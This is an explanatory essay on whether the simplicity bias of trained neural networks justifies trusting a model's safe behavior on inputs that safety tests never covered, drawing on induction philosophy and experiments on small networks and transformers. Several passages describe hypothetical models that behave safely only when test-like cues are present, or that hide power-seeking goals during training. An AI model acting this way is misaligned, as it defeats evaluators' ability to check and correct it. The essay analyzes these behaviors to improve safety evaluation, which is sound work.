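# Whether the simplicity bias of trained networks justifies trusting safe behavior beyond the tests

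## Why do passed safety tests leave a model's other behavior open?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning process to settle on a simple function when many functions fit its training data equally well. Researchers have measured such a tendency in artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models and image classifiers. It matters to AI safety because a developer checks a model's behavior on thousands of inputs before release, but in use the model meets millions that nobody tried. If training favors simple functions, and if the simple function that fits the good test results is also safe, the developer has a reason to expect good behavior on the untested inputs. The second condition doesn't follow from the first, because a simple function can be dangerous.

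### Networks, training and tests

A neural network computes a function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic, and the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, determine which function it computes. The same arrangement of layers, called the architecture, computes a different function with different weights. Large language models have billions of weights or more.

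Training sets the network's weights, usually by gradient descent, starting from random values. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next batch. The procedure never checks inputs outside the training data, so the network's behavior on them is a by-product of the final weights.

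Passed tests leave a model's other behavior open because countless functions fit any given set of examples perfectly and differ elsewhere. A network's architecture doesn't limit it to the sensible ones. Evidence for this comes from a well-known 2017 experiment, described in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026). Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on the result. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also did well on new images. Since the same architecture can fit random labels, something else about the training or the data must explain that success.

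In a safety evaluation, or test, people give a trained model a set of inputs and judge whether its behavior is safe. The inputs may be requests for dangerous instructions or simulated office tasks with an opportunity to cheat. Unlike training, evaluation does not change the model's weights. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats evaluation as an inference from test performance to conditions outside the test, and lists three requirements for it: a sample large enough to separate a real difference from noise, test inputs that represent those of actual use, and good behavior that carries over beyond the test items. Running more tests of the same kind solves the sample size problem but does little to meet the other two requirements.

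Evaluators also see only what a model does. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes this point about tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. The tests recorded actions, such as whether the model changed a configuration file, so a model that has situational awareness but does not act on it can produce the same record as a model that lacks it.

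### How many functions pass the same tests

A small case makes the gap countable. Suppose that seven facts, each true or false, describe every situation that some system can meet, and that the system either acts or refrains. There are 2^7 = 128 possible situations. A function assigns one of two responses to each of them, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. (Small networks with seven binary inputs also serve as a test bed in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), because the space is small enough to study closely.)

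Suppose evaluators check 64 of the 128 situations and find the right response in every one. About 18 quintillion (2^64) functions agree with all their results, but only one of these also gives the right response in every remaining situation. In any single untested situation, half of these functions output "act" and half output "refrain". Each further test halves the number of functions that fit, but even after 127 tests two remain, and they disagree about the last case. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the general rule: with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observed cases, k^(n−m) functions fit the observations, and they split evenly over the possible outputs at every unobserved input.

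No one could come close to checking half of a real model's inputs. A language model that reads text in units from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible inputs that are only twenty units long.

Programs in general can also pass a finite set of tests and then fail at a later step or on an untested input. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a program that counts down from a number d and then performs a forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. If the testers watch for 1,000 steps, a program with d = 499 passes, then breaks the rule at step 1,001. Another program returns 0 promptly on every input except one, on which it runs forever. That input can lie outside any finite set the testers choose.

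Random sampling can support stronger conclusions than this kind of counting suggests, because the counting only covers what is logically possible. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a thousand. The chance that 3,000 randomly drawn tests all miss it is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Passing 3,000 random tests is therefore decent evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, though a rate below that could still mean hundreds of failures in a million uses.

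But this calculation is valid only if the inputs in use come from the same source, with the same frequencies, as the inputs in the test. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of learning from samples, starts with an assumption of this sort, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. The assumption fails under distribution shift, when the inputs a model meets in use differ from those in its training or tests. Widely used models ordinarily face such shift. Users bring new tasks, some users deliberately search for inputs that the developer overlooked, and evaluators cannot safely stage the situations that worry them most.

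Safety cases, which are written arguments that an AI system is safe, also rely on the assumption. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a typical example in which two earlier versions of a language model have run safely for over a year, the new version matches or beats their benchmark scores, and the developer infers that the new version is safe. According to the paper, confidence in such an inference depends on how well the tests represent and cover the conditions of use, and no induction guarantees future behavior.

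### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

How to justify inferences from seen to unseen cases is an old problem in philosophy. The Scottish philosopher David Hume used the example of bread. People expect the next loaf to nourish them because bread with the same look and feel has done so before. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argued that every inference from experience depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle and sets out Hume's case against proving it. Pure logic cannot prove it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because it is circular to argue that the future will resemble the past on the grounds that it always has.

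Hume thought that habit, not reasoning, leads people to expect new cases to resemble past ones, and he did not advise them to stop relying on it. Philosophers have since proposed many other answers to the problem. But even if we grant that new cases resemble past ones, passed safety tests still leave a model's other behavior open, for a reason given by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman.

Goodman's *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955) defines the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If every emerald examined before t has been green, then every one has also been grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for an emerald first examined after t, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue. Both predictions assume that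 unexamined emeralds resemble examined ones, but the first assumes they are alike in being green and the second in being grue.

Whether "grue" looks more contrived than "green" depends on the vocabulary one starts with. "Grue" can seem like a trick because its definition mentions a time and the meaning of "green" does not. Goodman therefore added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green": grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise. Goodman wrote, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." He never doubted that emeralds will stay green, but he objected that "the future resembles the past" gives no reason to think so until someone specifies which respects count.

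Goodman called the step from examined to unexamined cases projection. His riddle applies directly to AI, where projecting means inferring a model's behavior on untested inputs from its behavior on tested ones. Ebtekar and colleagues coin the word "saferous" for behavior that is safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training and testing but not in use, every safe response on record fits both safe and saferous behavior, so the developer cannot tell from the record which of the two they have trained. Ebtekar and colleagues see most jailbreaks, the prompts users write to get around a model's safety training, as ways of making such a condition fail.

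*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a toy example of what E might be. An agent crosses a grid that contains lava. During evaluation the grid has guardrails, and the agent takes the safe route around the lava. Without the guardrails, it cuts through the lava. An evaluator who always tests with guardrails gets identical results from this agent and from one that avoids lava everywhere, so a pass shows only that the agent is one of those that behave safely when guardrails are present. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often real models behave this way, but it does show that E can be any feature that accompanies testing, not just a date.

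### Why every learner needs a bias

The no-free-lunch theorems are machine learning's version of Hume's problem of induction. Averaged over all possible functions, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other, or better than guessing. A method therefore succeeds in practice only because its bias happens to suit the functions it is used to learn.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorems with an example about bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Four combinations of answers remain possible. Any prediction gets both bowls right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last.

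However, they object to the average because it gives equal weight to every function. This describes a world in which the past carries no information about anything, and they see no reason to assume such a world. A weaker claim survives their criticism, which is that any method that works from data alone fails in some situations where another method would succeed. Learning a bias from earlier problems doesn't remove this limit and leads back to Hume's circle, because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, learning which bias works is itself a learning problem and the same count applies to it.

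Every learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning process produce one function rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. In a neural network, this bias is mostly unintended and can come from the architecture, the random starting weights and the way gradient descent updates them.

A simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward functions that are simple by some stated measure. Most people have one when they look at dots on graph paper. Take three dots at (4, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 11). The straight line y = x runs through all of them. So does the curve y = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), because the added product is zero at each dot. At x = 12 the line gives 12 and the curve gives 44; at x = 0 the line gives 0 and the curve −352. Ebtekar and colleagues use the same pair of formulas, in a clock-like arithmetic with 19 numbers, to make the point that the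 dots themselves do not favor the line. The person looking at them does. (By what measure a network's function counts as simple is a harder matter than it is for lines and cubics.)

A bias toward straight lines can also mislead. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines to forecast the following weeks. The lines fit decently between the points, but the forecast beyond them falls forever, while real energy rises and falls with the day. More data of the same kind would improve the fit inside the logged period but not the forecast outside it, because the bias causes the error.

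Safety tests show that a model behaves well on the inputs evaluators tried, but functions that agree on those inputs can differ on the others the model will meet in use. The tests did not shape the model, so they can only rule out functions that fail them. Which of the remaining functions the developer has depends on the training that produced the model. Researchers can study the biases of training by experiment, unlike the uniformity of nature. This raises the question of whether a known bias of training can serve as the uniformity assumption that safety tests need, which is that the model will behave as well on other inputs as it did on the tested ones.

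## How would a preference for simple functions close that gap?

A preference for simple functions would make some of the functions that pass the tests far more likely than others. In the example with seven true-or-false facts, half of the functions that passed the tests gave the wrong response in any one untested situation. That fraction is the chance that a model misbehaves there only if training is equally likely to produce every function that passes them.

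*Counting arguments in AI safety* explains the difference with a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle. The chance is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point on that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. The possible chords are the same in all three cases, so the answer depends on the process that picks one.

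Training also selects among the functions that fit the examples, and it favors some over others. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give the example of a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million such problems, and the number of functions that fit the 992 has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions get most other sums wrong, yet networks trained this way do generalize to new problems. Networks can also learn functions that generalize badly. When researchers rewarded networks for poor performance on other data, the networks fit the training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones.

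Belrose and Pope conclude that training strongly favors networks that generalize the way people want, since deep learning would otherwise have no economic value. They wrote to rebut one particular worry, that AI systems will behave well only as a means to some hidden goal. As a general argument for trusting safety tests, the idea needs four premises, and each raises questions of its own:

1. Among the functions that fit the training data, training favors simple ones. What is the evidence that real networks have this preference?
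2. Researchers know the measure of simplicity that training favors. Which measure is it, has anyone proved that functions that are simple by that measure generalize, and can knowledge of the bias predict how a network extrapolates?
3. The preference describes the finished model, after all stages of training. Why, then, can a late and narrow stage change a language model's behavior broadly?
4. The safe function is the simplest one that fits the training data and passes the tests. When is the simplest such function an unsafe one? Is behaving well only under test simpler than behaving well everywhere, and when do real models behave differently under test than in use?
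5. So the model is probably safe on inputs that nobody tested. How probably, and can anyone compute the failure rate in an untested domain from a tested one?

Only premise 4 mentions safety. Someone could establish everything before it and still have no reason to trust the model.

If all the premises held, the known simplicity bias could be used to rank by probability the functions that pass the tests, which test results alone cannot do. Under premise 4, a safe function would rank highest. Passing would then be evidence of a latent safety property, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls it, rather than evidence that the model has learned to pass.

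### A simple world and a simple network

People can sometimes predict what a network will do even when the network is wrong about the world. Sterkenburg and colleagues use an example about mangoes that helps to show this. Suppose a network learns to tell good mangoes from bad ones by color and softness, and its training favors straight dividing lines. On a chart of color against softness, the network classifies every mango on one side of some line as good. If the good mangoes really lie in scattered patches, the network will misclassify many of them. But anyone who knows that it uses a straight line can estimate where the line runs from a modest number of its classifications, and can then predict most of the others, including the wrong ones.

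So we only have to assume that the network is simple to predict its outputs, but to expect those outputs to be right about mangoes, we also have to assume that mangoes are simple in the same way.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* shows that a small network could learn a simple function and still be wrong on inputs outside its training set when the target function was complex. The researchers chose a target function on 128 possible inputs and trained networks on half of them, starting from 1,000 random points. Networks with a strong simplicity bias predicted the other half well when the target was simple and poorly when it was very complex. The function they reached most often was typically simpler than the target.

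Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to explain why simple functions should be right so often, and Sterkenburg and colleagues review their answers. One proposal is that the world is simple, or at least that inquiry has to presume so. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people build simple patterns into data when they collect and organize it. A more modest view is that simplicity suits some domains and not others. The review cites Teney and colleagues, who found that a common kind of network has a nearly ideal bias for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data.

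A safety evaluator can set this debate aside, because the evaluator is predicting the behavior of a network that people made. The evaluator can check whether a given kind of training produces simple functions by training many networks from different random starting weights on known data and seeing which functions come out. Hume's inquirer could not run a check like this, because nobody can rerun nature from a different starting point.

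The philosopher John Norton, in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2022), argues that all good inductive inference relies on facts about a particular domain rather than on a universal rule, and that people can control the risk of an inference by investigating those facts. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a few tests can show that a car is safe to drive, because it will behave similarly in many other situations, but that nobody can assume this of AI agents. Engineers can assume it of cars because they know how brakes and steering work. A well-understood simplicity bias would be comparable knowledge about networks.

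The evaluator still faces part of Hume's problem of induction, because using the results of past training experiments means assuming that the next training run will work as the earlier ones did. But every engineer relies on experience in this way, and this assumption is much weaker than assuming that a model will behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones.

Knowledge of training could also help predict an agent's behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from behavioral data alone, assuming that an internal model of the world guides the agent. Evidence about which functions training favors is separate from behavioral data, so it might narrow down predictions that such data leaves open.

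A preference for simple functions lets the evaluator predict the model's behavior, but a predictable model can still be unsafe. A network that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and helps with everything else is simple and predictable, but it is dangerous because it helps with harmful requests that don't contain that word.

### What training selects and what tests reveal

The simplicity bias acts while training fits a function to the training data, before the safety tests are run. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study of small networks, describes training with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Each function starts with a prior probability, which is the chance that a network with random weights computes it. Any function that gets a training example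 wrong then drops to zero probability, and the others keep their relative weights. Any difference in probability among the functions that fit the data therefore comes from the prior. The results of gradient descent roughly match this calculation, although it does not draw functions at random in this way.

An evaluator can apply the same arithmetic to test results by ruling out every function that would have failed, but this changes only what the evaluator believes.

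Tests can influence training indirectly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, and revise the training when they dislike what they see. Over several rounds, the tests help select the model that people end up using. Ideally, this selects for the behavior the developers intended. But if developers train on material that closely resembles their tests, they may teach the model to behave well specifically in tests.

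### Three kinds of rule that pass the same tests

An example with numbers shows what the bias can and cannot do for the evaluator. Suppose the prior weight of a rule that takes K bits to write down is 2^−K, so that each extra bit halves it. (Small networks follow roughly this pattern.) A language model has passed every safety test so far, and three kinds of rule would explain its record:

- Rule A is to refuse harmful requests. It takes 20 bits.
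- A type B rule is to refuse harmful requests only if some cue typical of tests is present. There are 1,000 of these rules, each with a different cue, and each takes 32 bits.
- Rule C is to refuse when alarming words appear. It takes 15 bits.

The lengths in bits are invented, and real rules would be much longer, but only the differences in length affect the relative weights. A single type B rule is 12 bits longer than rule A, so it has 1/4,096 of A's weight, and all 1,000 together have about 0.24 times A's weight. Rule C is 5 bits shorter than A, so it has 32 times A's weight. Dividing each weight by the total, about 33.2, gives a probability.

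| Rule | Weight relative to A | Probability after the tests so far | Probability after one more pass, on a harmful request without alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse harmful requests | 1 | 3% | 80% |
| B: refuse them only when a test-like cue is present (1,000 rules) | 0.24 in total | 0.7% | 20% |
| C: refuse when alarming words appear | 32 | 96% | 0% |

After a perfect record, the model has a 3% chance of following the safe rule. If every harmful request in the test suite contains alarming words and every test has the cues typical of tests, all these rules give the right response every time, so another 10,000 passes on such tests would not change the rules' weights. Comparison with other models doesn't help either. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the example of a developer who considers a new language model safe because it does at least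 as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. If the older models followed rule A and the new one followed rule C, their scores on tests like these would be identical.

A test is informative only if the rival rules give different results on it. Suppose the evaluators ask how to read a roommate's messages without her noticing. The request is harmful but contains no alarming words, so rule A requires a refusal and rule C does not. If the model refuses, that eliminates rule C, and the probability of rule A rises from 3% to about 80%. A harmless request with an alarming word, such as how to kill a frozen program, would also distinguish them, because only rule C requires a refusal.

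But before the evaluators ask about the roommate's messages, there is a 96% chance that the model follows rule C and will fail. A failure would still be useful, because the developers could add similar requests to the training data. Rule C would then no longer fit the data, and if training picked again among the remaining rules in proportion to their weights, it would pick A about 80% of the time. The bias would help the developers here only because they had changed the training data.

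The type B rules are harder to remove. Each agrees with rule A whenever its cue is present, so the evaluators have to run tests without that cue. If they managed this for half of the 1,000 cues, the probability of A would rise from 80% to 89%. They cannot remove a cue they haven't thought of, though, and some cues may be inseparable from testing. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* asks for similar evidence about what drives a model's behavior. It criticizes existing methods for describing behavior under familiar conditions instead of producing evidence that distinguishes competing explanations. Such evidence matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, a model that wants long-run power and one that wants a high score on the current task can act identically in training, then very differently in use.

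Long rules can matter despite their low individual weights because there are so many of them. There are 4,096 different 12-bit strings. If each string specified a usable cue, there would be 4,096 type B rules, and together they would weigh exactly as much as rule A. In the small networks with a strong simplicity bias, the number of functions rose with complexity almost as fast as their individual weights fell. A random network was therefore about as likely to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity, even though any particular complex function was very improbable.

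The penalty for length makes each type B rule unlikely, but it also makes rule C likely. Belrose and Pope use a similar bias to argue against rules like B. They say networks favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a model that behaves well only under test must change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle cue. This is a reason to doubt that training produces such models, but it does not count against rule C. One commenter on their essay agrees that training should favor simpler goals but says the simplest way to generalize may not be the one people want.

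*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further and treats extreme simplicity as a warning sign. If engineers have struggled with a problem for decades, a trivial solution probably relies on superficial features that happen to work in the training data, and it can succeed even on held-out test data. The paper uses a deliberately limited network to detect such shortcuts in a dataset. Evaluators could do something similar with a safety test suite. If a filter that only checks for a list of alarming words gets a perfect score, the suite does not distinguish rule A from rule C.

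Rule A might also be shorter than the example assumes. A language model learns a great deal about harm from human writing before its safety training begins, so "refuse harmful requests" could be a short rule for it, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that developers may make the motives they intend especially salient to the model. If rule C took 25 bits instead of 15, the probability of A would be 78% after the original tests alone. Whether the simplicity bias supports trust in the model or counts against it therefore depends on a ten-bit difference, and the tests that the model has already passed provide no information about that difference.

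## What is the evidence that trained networks prefer simple functions?

The most direct evidence comes from untrained networks. If an architecture with random weights computes simple functions far more often than complex ones, training starts out biased toward them. Researchers have also studied what networks learn first, and compared networks trained by gradient descent with networks found by random search. Most of this work used small networks, so applying it to large language models is partly inference.

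### Networks with random weights

Each setting of a network's weights gives one function, but many settings can give the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied this map from weights to functions in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Their network had seven true-or-false inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one true-or-false output, and it could compute almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. They drew its weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up. If every function had an equal share of the weight settings, they would almost certainly never have seen the same function twice.

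Some functions came up again and again. Their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common item is a thousandth as common as the first. Nobody can draw enough networks to observe the rarest functions, but if the law holds for all functions, the most probable one is about 10^39 times as probable as the least. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the relationship between rank and frequency.

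The common functions were also simple. To measure simplicity, the researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, its outputs for all the inputs in a fixed order. They then calculated the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of data compression and roughly counts the distinct patterns needed to rebuild the string. They used it in place of the ideal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string, because no algorithm can compute that for every string. A string of 128 zeros has very low Lempel-Ziv complexity, an alternating string has low complexity, and a typical string of 128 coin tosses has high complexity. All the functions with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

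The results fit a bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived for a wide range of processes that turn random inputs into outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, and K(f) is the approximate complexity of f. The constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

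The bound follows from an argument about codes. Someone who knows the architecture and the rule for drawing weights could, in principle, work out the probability of every function, then give short codewords to likely functions and long ones to unlikely functions, much as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. An efficient code spends about log2(1/P(f)) bits on each function, so a function with probability 1/1,024 gets a codeword of about ten bits. The codeword, together with a description of the architecture and the drawing rule, describes the function completely. If the description of the architecture and rule is short, a function can be probable only if it has a short description.

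However, the bound only limits how probable complex functions can be. An architecture that gave all 2^128 functions the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove that any map is biased, so the evidence for a bias in networks is the counting experiment. They also found that more probable functions were simpler in a four-layer image network, although they could compare those functions only by the labels each function gave to 1,000 images.

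These correlations don't show whether the simplicity bias causes trained networks to generalize. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* describes a more telling experiment, in which the researchers weakened the bias. They did this through the activation function, a fixed operation that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The common activation function ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, the bias barely depends on the size of the random starting weights. With tanh, which squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1, larger starting weights weaken the bias.

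In a further experiment, ten-layer tanh networks learned a target function on half of the 128 inputs and predicted the rest. On simple targets, networks with large starting weights made significantly more errors than networks with small ones, and typically settled on functions more complex than the target. The networks with large starting weights also did badly on very complex targets. Because the architecture, data and training method stayed the same, this is good evidence that the simplicity bias causes the success on simple targets.

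Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. That was not enough, because complex functions are so numerous. With the full bias, the number of functions at each level of complexity roughly cancels the penalty on each one. A slightly weaker penalty is enough to make a random network's function almost certainly complex. For example, if each of the roughly 2^K functions of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 are together 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as functions of complexity near zero.

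Larger starting weights also raised the error on new images in networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs. When the researchers mislabeled a quarter and then half of the training digits, which made the target function more complex, the networks with the stronger simplicity bias lost some of their advantage. The researchers could not do the full probability calculation for networks this large, so explaining these results by simplicity relies partly on the networks' resemblance to the small ones.

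### What networks learn first

Networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. Rahaman and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with different frequencies. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes. This tendency is called spectral bias. Small random changes to the trained weights also disrupted the high-frequency waves more, which suggests that functions with high frequencies occupy a smaller share of the possible weight settings. If so, spectral bias and the results on random weights may have a common cause.

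Designers can strengthen the bias without intending to. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) studied models that forecast series such as electricity use. Many of these models read a series in patches of several consecutive values. The paper compared two versions of the Chronos-Bolt model on a signal that combined a slow wave and a fast one, and the version with patches of 16 values largely failed to capture the fast wave. Large patches work well on the usual benchmarks, where slow variation tends to dominate, but they can hurt forecasts of chaotic systems, where fast variation carries essential information.

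Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. The simplest patterns in text are the frequencies of single tokens, followed by the frequencies of pairs. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024) found that language models match these frequencies early in training and learn longer patterns later.

They ran a related test on image networks, using artificial images that shared only simple statistics with the real ones, such as the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. The networks classified these images well early in training but later lost this ability, which shows that they relied on the simple statistics at first and then came to depend on something more complex.

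Rende and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found a similar order in transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. They altered copies of a body of text to preserve only the relationships among up to a chosen number of tokens. Using these copies, they showed that transformers stop improving on relationships among a few tokens while still learning relationships among many.

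The order in which a network learns patterns is weaker evidence about the finished model than the experiments on random weights are. A network that learns simple patterns first will go on to learn complex ones as long as they reduce the loss, and a language model trains on enough text to learn a great many. The order matters most when the patterns learned first leave few errors to correct. For example, if the rule "refuse when alarming words appear" fits all of a model's safety training, further training will do little to replace it with a subtler rule.

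### Transformers and small changes to the input

Another line of work measures simplicity by sensitivity, which is how readily a function's output changes when one part of the input changes. Take functions of seven true-or-false facts. A function that ignores all of them has a sensitivity of 0. A function that copies the first fact has a sensitivity of 1, because changing that fact always changes the output and changing any other never does. The parity function, which reports whether the number of true facts is odd, has the maximum sensitivity of 7. (Parity is easy to describe in a few words, so low sensitivity and short description are different kinds of simplicity.)

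*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra et al., 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. With random weights, transformers were more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of low sensitivity, meaning functions whose output rarely changes when a single input changes. During training, both learned low-sensitivity functions first, but the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions. Both were also trained on tasks where only a few of many inputs mattered and some training labels were wrong. The transformers did almost perfectly on new inputs, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and generalized poorly.

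Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer a mathematical explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They prove that if a transformer's output is sensitive to many parts of a long input, its weights must sit at an isolated point, where slight changes spoil the function. Weights that compute parity, for example, exist, but gradient descent has trouble finding them and staying there. In *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva and colleagues (2024) found the same bias toward low sensitivity in image and language tasks. When they randomly altered parts of the input, the outputs of transformers changed less than those of several other architectures.

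Low sensitivity suggests that a model will treat similar requests similarly, which is relevant to safety, but sensitivity is an average over inputs and can hide a dependence on one cue. Suppose requests differ only in whether they are harmful and whether they contain a test-like cue. The rule "refuse harmful requests" has a sensitivity of 1, because changing harmfulness always alters the response and changing the cue never does. Under the rule "refuse harmful requests if a test-like cue is present", the number of single changes that would alter the response is 2 for harmful requests with the cue, 1 for requests with only one of the two features, and 0 for requests with neither. If the four cases are equally common, the average is also 1. In this example, a preference for low average sensitivity therefore gives no reason to expect the safe rule.

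### Does the bias come from the architecture or from gradient descent?

An evaluator who wants to use the simplicity bias needs to know where it comes from. If it comes almost entirely from the architecture, experiments on networks with random weights are a good guide to trained networks. If much of it comes from gradient descent, changing the training settings could change which function the network learns.

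Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the comparison on a large scale. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent.) They trained a network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using the same 10,000 images each time but different random starting weights. After each run they recorded how the network labeled 100 new images, which can be labeled even or odd in about 10^30 ways.

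They then estimated which labelings would result from drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit all 10,000 training images. Nobody could do this directly, so they used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide layers. Under both methods, the same few dozen labelings made up 90% of the probability. Labelings that turned up under both accounted for 97.7% of the gradient descent runs. The average error on the new images was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random selection. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other architectures, other variants of gradient descent, and data that included movie reviews and pictures of clothing. They conclude that the architecture is the main source of the bias and that the training method makes smaller adjustments.

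Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided the approximation by drawing random weights until they found networks that fit every training example. This is feasible only when there are very few examples. The networks they found classified new examples about as accurately as networks trained by gradient descent.

But Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that this comparison had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. They repeated it with a small image network and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, against 82.8% for guessing weights at random. With standard, properly scaled starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%.

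This happens because large starting weights produce large outputs, which make the loss very small once the network classifies every training image correctly. Gradient descent then stalls with the boundary between the two classes still close to some of the training images. With smaller starting weights, gradient descent keeps changing the weights, and the boundary ends up farther away. The scale of the weights does not affect random guessing, because multiplying all the weights in one layer of this ReLU network by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which one is larger.

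Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from randomly found networks that already fit all the training images. Further training almost always improved accuracy on new images. They infer that the functions that generalize best occupy only a small part of the weight settings that fit the data, and that gradient descent is itself biased toward that part.

Changing the size of the network further separated the effects of gradient descent and architecture. Wider layers improved gradient descent's results but left random guessing's about the same, so the benefit of width comes from gradient descent. Extra layers made random guessing worse and gradient descent either worse or no better, which suggests that the architecture is responsible for the harm from depth. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets had at most a few dozen images and deep networks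 do well when data is plentiful.

Theory gives some support to the view that architecture matters a great deal. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, analyze an imaginary learner that picks at random, with equal probability, among all the weight settings in a fixed range that fit the training data. Suppose that the network has layers of width W and depth D, and that a smaller network of width w and depth d could also explain the data. They prove that, with high probability, the learner's error rate on new inputs is at most about

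w × d × W × D / n

where n is the number of training examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the data requires a small network twice as wide, the bound on the error doubles.

The proof works because a vast number of settings of the large network compute the same function as one small network. For example, if some of the large network's neurons pass nothing on to later layers, their incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. A function that a small network can compute leaves many neurons free in this way, so it takes up a larger share of the settings than a function that needs the whole network. Madhow and Wang extend the result to training data with some wrong labels.

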